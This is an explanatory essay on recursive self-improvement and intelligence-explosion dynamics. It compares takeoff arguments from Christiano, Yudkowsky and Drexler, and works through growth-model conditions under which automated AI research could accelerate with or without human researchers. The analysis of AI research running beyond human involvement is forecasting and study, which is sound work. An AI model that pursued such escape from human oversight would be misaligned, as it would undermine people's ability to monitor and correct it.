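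A decade later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took Hanson's side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He observed that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone has an AI that is brilliant at improving AI, someone will therefore have one that is a little less good at it, and that AI will already be speeding up research. Christiano forecast on this basis that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. He called this a "slow" takeoff, but it means that AI has large effects sooner than in a fast one, because less capable systems already speed up growth.

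Christiano's reasoning also implies that AI's independence from people would be one more stage in an acceleration that began with assistance. If AI were already far better than people at AI research when it stopped needing them, laboratories would have had good reason to hand over the work earlier. So the handover should come when AI and people are about equally good, and the pace just afterwards should be close to the pace just before, which would already be fast.

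In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that 95 per cent of the ingredients often produce far less than 95 per cent of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain but have no space programme, and a pile of uranium just short of the critical size produces very little power. Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution never selected them for their usefulness in building technology, whereas AI companies continually select their models for usefulness, so AI should become useful more smoothly.

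The evidence so far favours Christiano on the order of events. AI that needs a lot of help came first, and laboratories found it useful straight away. His economic forecast is still open, since world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period. Smooth progress up to now does not rule out a later jump, because the uranium pile also showed little sign of a self-sustaining reaction until it was nearly large enough.

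### Drexler's loop without a self-improver

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, rejected the picture of a machine that rewrites itself. His 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute starts from the premise that advances in AI will allow people to gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so advances in AI will automate and speed up that research too, which brings further advances.

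This argument does not require a single machine that improves itself. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing tests, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. A single agent that did them all would be harder to build and would add nothing useful. He saw such agents as possible products of AI development, but not as a natural part of the process. A developer can gather data from many copies of a system, use the data to build a better version, then test and release it, instead of having the system rewrite itself. In a talk reproduced in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described the result as a technology base "being advanced at AI speed".

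Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives an example from before language models. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for every new type of network, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano then automated the mathematics. This allowed many more people to build neural networks, and some of them made better tools. Drexler calls this kind of feedback "human-mediated" because it depends on people to make the next tool.

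This account describes the present better than seed AI does. Laboratories train new models and release them as fixed versions, and no model rewrites itself in the way Yudkowsky described. Drexler's picture of many narrow tools has proved less accurate, since one general model now writes code, analyses results and grades other models. In a later essay, he accepts that language models are general in a more integrated way, and adds that the loop doesn't depend on how general any one tool is.

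But a process with no self-improving agent doesn't necessarily keep people in it. Drexler's premise covers all human tasks, so his process ends with AI research almost completely automated, though people could still guide and monitor it from outside. In 2019 he expected basic innovations to depend on human insight only "for some time to come". He also writes in his essay that removing one bottleneck brings a small change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution, and on that point he and Yudkowsky largely agree. Drexler's argument shows that a recursive process can begin, and go a long way, with people working between the tools, but it doesn't settle how fast the process can get while they remain there.

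### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the process can run well without people and asks what the "self" is. Every such loop depends on an automatic signal to replace a person's judgement of what counts as better. Recent models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Salvaggio argues that this doesn't show progress in the other skills a model would need to improve itself. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Teams of AI agents are often copies of one model, so without varied input their choices converge and they repeat themselves.

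His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. It used research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AI agents investigated the same questions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, responding to feedback and recognising when to abandon a failed approach and start again.

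This is a good objection to a sealed machine that judges its own work, but it applies less well to loops that take in information from outside. AlphaEvolve's edits, for example, had to run faster on real chips, and agreement among copies of Gemini could not have changed the timings. The comparison with a microphone also supports a narrower conclusion than Salvaggio draws from it. Each pass through the amplifier makes the screech louder, so the loop does amplify, but it amplifies the wrong thing. AI research faces a similar risk, since a laboratory could make rapid progress on whatever its tests measure without improving the skills they miss.

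The objection does not rule out a loop in which people supply the missing judgement. The "self" that improves is then the whole laboratory, including its staff, models, tests and computers. Salvaggio accepts that automating variety is "not an impossible task", and later agents may do better than those in the experiment. Until they do, his evidence is a reason to keep people in the loop, whereas Yudkowsky saw them mainly as a limit on its speed.

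## What makes the feedback loop accelerate, and is independence one of the conditions?

Yudkowsky's *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, is hard to measure for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a comparable number by multiplying three quantities that laboratories could in principle estimate. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or chips. AI's ability to work without people is not one of the three quantities. It can affect their size, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the product to exceed 1.

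### Why progress slows when effort stays fixed

The derivation starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that a laboratory with twice the *A* needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. Let *R* stand for research effort, which in Jones's model means the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, efficiency improves at the rate

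d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^φ,

where ^ means "to the power of". The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. If λ is 0.7, for example, 1 per cent more research effort makes improvements arrive 0.7 per cent faster. Jones expected λ to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The other exponent, φ, measures the effect of what researchers have already found. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

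Progress counts as accelerating when the percentage gain per year rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives that growth rate, *R*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1). If *R* stays the same, the growth rate rises with *A* only when φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that puts φ well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. A fixed group of researchers without AI would therefore improve algorithms by a smaller percentage each year.

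In practice, progress has been fairly steady because laboratories have kept adding researchers and chips. The growth rate stays constant when the extra effort offsets the growing difficulty, and efficiency then grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. Economists can estimate it from the growth rates of efficiency and effort without knowing λ or φ.

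### The path through AI capability

Once AI contributes to research, a gain in efficiency also raises research effort, because it makes the AI more capable. Let *C* stand for AI capability. Two more elasticities describe this effect. The first, κ (kappa), is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and training compute stays fixed. The second, θ (theta), is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

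Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Capability then rises by κ per cent, research effort by θ × κ per cent, and the pace of discovery by λ × θ × κ per cent. The pace of discovery also changes by φ per cent directly, as in Jones's model. For the growth rate to rise, the two effects must add up to more than the 1 per cent by which *A* itself has grown:

φ + λ × θ × κ > 1.

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive as long as φ is below 1, gives

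[λ/(1 − φ)] × θ × κ > 1.

| Term | Symbol | Rough value in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | *r* = λ/(1 − φ) | 1 |
| Response of research effort to capability | θ | No direct estimate, perhaps 0.09 |
| Response of capability to efficiency | κ | 6.5 |

If the product is below 1, each improvement adds too little extra effort to offset the growing difficulty, so the growth rate falls. AI may still make research much faster than it would be without AI. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

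A laboratory can move from one regime to another because any of the three terms can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which they think could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, kernels that already run at half of a chip's full efficiency can become at most twice as fast. If AI helped most with kernels, the product of the three terms might exceed 1 for a while and then drop as the kernels approached that limit.

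### An example in which research needs people

Nothing in the derivation requires research to be possible without people. Suppose that research effort is

*R* = *L*^0.5 × *C*^θ,

where *L* is the number of human researchers. If *L* is zero, so is *R*, however capable the AI. This laboratory can never do without its staff. Now let the return to research be 1 and the response of capability to efficiency 6.5, as in the table above. To put times on the doublings, also assume that λ is 1 and φ is 0, which is one way of getting a return of 1, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months.

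| | θ = 0.09 | θ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three terms | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Length of the first four doublings, in months | 8, 11, 14, 19 | 8, 6.5, 5.3, 4.3 |
| Research effort with no people | Zero | Zero |

In the right-hand column, progress keeps accelerating even though the laboratory never hires anyone and could not run for a day without its staff. Dismissing half the staff would cut research effort, and with it the pace of progress, by 29 per cent. But the product, which depends on θ and not on the number of people, would still be 1.3, so progress would start accelerating again from the lower level.

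This is why the condition holds human labour fixed instead of setting it to zero. A laboratory can still rely on the staff it already has, but not on adding more. The example depends on θ staying at 0.20 as AI improves. If people eventually become so scarce relative to AI that all the work has to wait for them, θ will fall and the acceleration may end.

### Full automation without acceleration

A laboratory that needs no people can still fail the condition. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through the simplest case, in which AI has replaced every researcher and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency lets the laboratory run 1 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows as fast as efficiency (θ × κ = 1), so the condition is met only if the return to research is above 1. With a return of 0.8, progress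 would slow down year after year.

The available estimates of the return are mostly above 1 but imprecise. Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of these areas, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. At the average of the central values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if nothing else held it back.

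That timing depends partly on the average estimate of λ, which is surprisingly high at 1.40. At that value, 10 per cent more researchers would produce about 14 per cent more discoveries, whereas Jones expected duplication to keep the increase below 10 per cent. If λ is set to 1 and the return stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The return itself may also be too high, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because the data come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth. Other gaps in the data bias the return downward. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements that laboratories make after a model's main training run.

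History may also be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change in the workforce. Epoch AI explains that the usual method estimates the effect of automation from how fast algorithms have improved and research inputs have grown, and it argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay an explosion. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the result of one experiment before designing another that depends on it.

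The simplest case also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI researchers and on chips for experiments, and the number of chips is fixed. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds only half a per cent to research effort, so the return to research has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With a return of 1.5, multiplying by one half gives 0.75, and this laboratory would slow down despite being fully automated, whereas the laboratory in the earlier example sped up even though it could not do without its staff.

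Nobody knows how far a shortage of chips would hold back automated research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting results. The versions differ on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't set off an intelligence explosion if they do, but it might if laboratories can keep learning from small experiments.

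Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives about even odds that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration once AI has taken over AI research. That seems reasonable because estimates of the return vary widely.

Full automation can still strengthen the loop. In the example with the formula *L*^0.5 × *C*^θ, part of research effort depends on a fixed number of people. If AI learned to do their work too, that part would also depend on capability, and θ would rise. Independence is one way to raise θ, and perhaps an important one, but the condition for acceleration is the same however a laboratory raises it.

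### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the product's current value. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is a little under four weeks of progress. One point is also the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

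They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power have each grown roughly threefold a year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compare models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Each point multiplies capability by about 2.7 on their scale for *C*, which gives the elasticity of 6.5. Another scale would change κ and θ in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

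With these values, the product exceeds 1 if θ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did. At the current pace of progress, a year of such gains would multiply research effort roughly eightfold.

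Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a point adds in practice, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which gives the product of 0.59 in the left-hand column of the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

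In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The survey is its weakest part, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff were also rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and not the Opus 4.8 that scores 16 points above the starting model. Several other assumptions could move the answer in either direction:

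| Assumption | θ today | θ needed |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, and labour is half of research effort | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for large training runs | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list | 0.09 | 0.07 |

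Two of the changes put the loop above the threshold. The one about timing is especially important because the condition depends on what the latest point adds, while the calibration uses an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point probably adds more than the average one.

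They also outline a way to estimate θ without a survey. The more AI contributes to research, the more a laboratory that spends efficiently will spend on running it, so AI's share of the research budget shows how much research effort depends on it. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI. θ is that percentage times AI's share of the budget. At 30 per cent, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending before the product exceeded 1, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would barely be enough.

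Laboratories don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, so this method puts laboratories further from the threshold than the survey does. The method has weaknesses too. The figure of 15 to 30 per cent combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and OpenAI's spending on AI for internal coding has been rising extremely fast. It also suggests that a laboratory at the threshold could still spend a large part of its budget on people.

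A more basic worry about the 6.5 is that much of the past gain may have needed growing computing power as well as better ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, so capability might respond less to new algorithms if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer the partial answer that laboratories may have looked for algorithms that suit huge runs because they were planning huge runs, and would look for different ones if the supply of chips were fixed.

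The index provides some evidence that the loop isn't far above the threshold. If efficiency were accelerating strongly, scores should have risen by more points each year, but Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear. A product slightly above 1 would be much harder to notice.

### Recursive criticality

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences derives a similar condition in a different way. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Suppose an improvement could make later research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain gets through testing, training and release. If the improvement also makes the next one 1 per cent harder to find, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 1, or 1.5. The effect of each improvement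 grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. According to Burtsev, a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

Burtsev calls the fraction that gets through "operational closure", which he separates from autonomy. Closure can be high in a laboratory where people check and adopt AI's contributions quickly, and low in one where AI works alone if most of its output fails evaluation or never reaches the next model. In that case, removing people might lower the reproduction number, because more bad changes would pass the early stages and fail later, or because nobody would notice the good ones. With AlphaEvolve's kernel, by contrast, engineers defined the problem and put the result to use, and the whole gain reached the training of Gemini.

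More money, chips or staff can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, just as changing the number of people did not change the product in the earlier example. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop sustains itself. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can also bring a distant milestone much closer, as Burtsev's simulations show. In them, AI passes one capability threshold, representing human-level AI, and later a higher one, representing superintelligence. Without feedback, it takes 24 years to pass the first threshold and 96 to pass the second. With feedback that never reaches a reproduction number of 1, the times fall to about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, they fall to 4.5 and just under 5 years. He chose the settings to show how the mechanism works, not to predict dates.

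In the simulations, self-amplification also ends by itself. Each simulation has a fixed limit that current methods can't pass, and ideas get harder to find as AI approaches it, until the reproduction number falls below 1 again. A new scientific idea that raised the limit could start another burst.

Burtsev finds that a group of organisations can be self-amplifying even when none of its members is self-amplifying alone. For example, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7, meaning that an improvement in either one leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there. On its own, each loop would die out. But if every improvement also leads to 0.4 of an improvement in the other laboratory, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, then each improvement leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 improvements across the pair in the next cycle, and the gains grow.

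In one of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that are all below 1 take only 2.8 years to get from the human-level threshold to the higher one because they share so much. Three secretive laboratories with stronger loops of their own take 6.1 years, despite putting in more research effort. The amount of sharing in these simulations is assumed, not measured, so we can't infer from them whether today's industry is above 1. But they do imply that a calibration for one company, such as the one for Anthropic, could be below 1 while the industry as a whole was above it. Hanson's view that improvement is spread across many organisations is therefore compatible with rapid acceleration, provided that enough of each gain reaches the others.

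### How long each round takes

In the earlier example with a product of 1.3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about three and a half years, which makes *A* infinite in the equations. Economists who use these equations don't expect that to happen, because something would run out first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the infinity comes mostly from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, since somebody or something has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work.

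Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a round always takes six months and squares a system's capability. Starting at 2, capability reaches 65,536 after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite. That would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, towards zero. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord doubts that this could happen, because new chips take time to make however fast their designers think.

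The length of a cycle also limits milder acceleration. If the reproduction number is 1.3 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.3-fold per cycle, or about 1.7-fold a year, however much research the laboratory does in each cycle.

By Amdahl's law, removing people from a round would shorten it by no more than the time their decisions take. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If people add two weeks to a round that would otherwise last four months, removing them shortens it by about a tenth. The proportional saving would be much greater in rounds without a long training run, such as those that improve the software tools around an existing model.

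### Paying for more chips

Everything so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. In practice, better AI earns more money, and companies spend much of it on computing power for training and experiments, which leads to better AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their model, research in one industry also makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

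The loops add up, so none of them has to pass the threshold alone. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a sum, and the product of the three terms is only one part of it. Another part is the extra revenue from each point of capability, multiplied by the effect of training compute on capability. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If the 14 points of capability gained each year were the only reason, each point would add about 8 per cent to revenue. Multiplying 0.08 by 6.5, the effect of training compute on capability, gives roughly 0.5, and adding the 0.59 from the research loop brings the total to about 1.1.

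That total is probably too high. Revenue also grows because customers are still learning to use existing models, and laboratories pay for much of their computing power with investors' money. But the sum shows how a loop that falls short on research alone could pass the threshold once AI's earnings pay for the chips. People would still be involved at every stage, as researchers, customers, chip engineers and builders of data centres.

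The economic loop is also slower. A laboratory can use a better algorithm within weeks, while new data centres and chip factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The economic loop could also fail if AI improves mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that customers pay for. If only the narrow abilities improve faster, research can speed up for a time without bringing in much more revenue.

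In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Ord's argument about generation times is a reason not to take "infinite" literally. Because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, it can't show that the combined loops would explode while people were still needed in software research. But it does assume that people still do 95 per cent of the research in the other sectors.

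Forethought expects the slower loops to be more likely to sustain acceleration. It estimates a chance of about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and about 80 per cent for producing more chips, compared with even odds for software. These estimates are judgements, but their order makes sense, because a factory can make more of a chip that already works without anyone needing a new idea.

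## Can acceleration last while people are still needed?

In the earlier example, a laboratory with a fixed staff kept accelerating because θ, the response of research effort to AI capability, stayed at 0.20 however capable the AI became. In practice θ might fall. As AI does its part of the work faster, people's part takes up a larger share of the total time, so further gains in AI make less difference. How soon this happens depends on whether people's share of the work keeps shrinking, and on how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of people.

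### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work in a research project and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their usual speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, which makes it 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, people's tenth would still limit the speed-up to ten.

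| AI's share of the work | AI ten times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A laboratory that AI has made 5.3 times faster can reach 9.2 times either by making its AI another ten times faster or by having AI learn enough tasks to cut people's share of the work from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If it does both, it reaches 50 times. Either improvement soon stops helping without the other.

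The law assumes that every project has the same tasks in the same proportions, and that AI neither speeds up people's part nor adds to it. Real projects differ in their tasks, and AI can shorten or lengthen people's part. A good summary of an experiment can help a researcher decide sooner what to do next, but a thousand results from AI agents can give the same researcher far more to read.

Staff also have to be able to move to the work that remains. A team might have ten researchers who each spend a tenth of the week deciding what to test and the rest writing code. If AI takes over the coding, all ten can spend the whole week deciding, and the team gets through ten times as many projects. In another team of ten, one person might make all the decisions, and already be busy all week, while the other nine write code. Automating the coding makes this team no faster unless some of the nine can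 decide as well as that person.

Under Amdahl's law, AI can speed up research a lot, but the acceleration can't last while people still have to do a fixed share of the work. If that share stays at 10 per cent, research effort can rise tenfold at most. Once effort stops rising, progress slows down again as ideas get harder to find.

### How far AI labour can replace people's

Laboratories can usually make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another to some extent, whereas Amdahl's law assumes they can't. With plenty of AI labour, for example, a team can test a hundred ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as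 in Amdahl's law. Below 1, the scarcer input still limits how far output can grow. Above 1, output can keep growing even if only one input grows.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the ceiling for AI research. If only people can do a fraction *h* of the tasks, a fixed staff with unlimited AI labour can do at most

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as much research as it could do alone. When people's share is 10 per cent and σ is zero, this gives the tenfold limit of Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370, and at the top of the paper's range, 0.83, it is about 760,000. The central value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and such models rely on estimates of how machines replace labour across the whole economy, so it may not hold inside an AI laboratory. The size of the ceiling is therefore very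 uncertain, but any value below 1 implies that there is one.

The ceiling affects research long before it stops growth. The table shows how much research a laboratory can do, compared with what its staff could do alone, when people's share of the tasks stays at 10 per cent. It gives AI labour as a multiple of the human staff.

| AI labour | Research if σ = 0 | Research if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
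| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 315 |

In the right-hand column, increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 makes research about six times as productive. The next tenfold increase only triples productivity, and the one after that raises it by about half. Each further gain in AI raises research effort by a smaller percentage, so θ falls, and a loop that was strong enough to accelerate eventually becomes too weak to do so.

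### A human share that keeps shrinking

The ceiling rises whenever AI learns a task that only people could do before. If σ is zero, cutting people's share from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5 raises the ceiling from 10 to 20 and then to 40. If the share keeps halving, it never reaches zero but the ceiling keeps doubling, so acceleration can last indefinitely while some of the work still needs people.

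For acceleration to last while people are still needed, their share of the tasks has to shrink fast enough. Tadepalli derives two conditions for a laboratory with a fixed staff and fixed chips. Each time cumulative research doubles, both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply have to more than double. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling doubles when people's share falls by about 24 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 7.6. If the only change is that AI takes less compute to run, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, which economists call the Baumol effect. If AI only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them.

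Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast people's share is shrinking. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do.

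On these central estimates, doubling total research cuts people's share by a factor of 2.5, more than the required 1.3. AI labour becomes 2.1 times as plentiful, barely above the required 2. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. In 80 per cent of the simulations, the efficiency of AI labour was a tighter limit than the need for people.

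The estimate for people's share is probably the weaker of the two, despite its wide margin. It assumes that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do every research task that takes a person up to ten hours. An experienced researcher might need only an afternoon to decide that a line of work is hopeless, yet that could be harder for AI than programming that takes a person a week. The estimate also assumes that people's share will keep shrinking at the same pace relative to progress, however small it becomes. If even 2 per cent of the work continues to need people, the ceiling stops rising.

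### Four models of automation

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about whether people's share would keep shrinking and what would follow if it did. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how automation might proceed:

| Model | What AI takes over | Progress | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | An ever larger fraction of the work, as faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | Productivity rises from perhaps 20 per cent above that of people alone to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times | Their involvement and understanding fall towards zero |
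| Fizzle | An ever larger fraction of the work | Research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early | They do less and less of the work |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising new research programmes | A manageable pace | They stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while further progress keeps calling for new kinds of work | Possibly very rapid | They remain central |

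If a laboratory reported only how fast it was improving, or only how much of its work AI did, at least two of the models would remain possible. Rapid progress is consistent with both the explosion and the expanding pie, even though they make opposite predictions about the role of people. Heavy automation alone doesn't distinguish the explosion from the fizzle, since the two models differ on how progress would respond to it.

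Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, because people on each side can explain away results that don't fit their view. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict rapid improvement once it was fixed. Successes are just as open to argument. AI has been taking over more and more tasks, but these may be unusually easy to describe and check, in which case fast progress through them only means that AI will reach the harder tasks sooner.

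The models can look alike at first. Suppose people do 50 per cent of the work at the start and their share halves every year. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to 2 at the start and to 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the following years. If 5 per cent of the work is permanently beyond AI and only the rest of people's share halves, the limits are 2, 3.6, 6.2, 9.4 and 13. After one year, the gap between 4 and 3.6 is too small to detect with laboratories' rough measures of productivity. The gap would be obvious by the fourth year, but AI would already be doing more than nine-tenths of the work in both cases.

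Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers whose tasks AI has taken over keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they did, that would be evidence for the expanding pie over the explosion, at least while it continued.

### New work for people

Toner and colleagues adapted their picture of the expanding pie from a post by Sayash Kapoor, who took part in the workshop. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. On this view, when a task becomes easy, researchers attempt things that were impractical before, and those bring problems that nobody had needed to solve. People therefore take on new work as well as keeping a shrinking remainder of the old.

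Narayanan made a version of this argument in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, so by Amdahl's law, automating all of it would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are arguably growing as coding shrinks. He compares the change to the move from rowing boats to modern ships, whose crews do dozens of specialised jobs in steering and running the ship instead of rowing.

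Narayanan expects effort in AI research to move from building systems to evaluating them. Every new ability of a general model must be tested in law, journalism and other fields, and he thinks this work is hard to automate because it requires judgement about what a good system should do.

His historical evidence is that several waves of programming tools each made programmers almost ten times as productive, while employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold. This is good evidence that making workers more productive can increase the demand for them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a compiler could not learn to do the new jobs it created, so only people could do them.

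Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this objection. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and some of their best-known opponents agree that "strong AGI", artificial general intelligence that matches or exceeds the best people at learning, adapting and generalising, would not be a normal technology. By definition, such a system would be at least as good as people at moving to new tasks when old ones disappeared, so the amount of work could grow without any of the new work needing people.

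This reply rebuts the claim that people will always be needed, but like Good's argument, it gets its conclusion from a definition. It doesn't show that laboratories will build such a system soon, or that AI research can't accelerate before they do. The opponents have a separate reason to expect one soon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a self-improvement loop and come out so capable that present claims about what it can't do will be irrelevant. But if the loop can't accelerate while research keeps creating new work for people, it can't be what removes the need for them. The prediction therefore depends on AI learning new kinds of work faster than research creates them.

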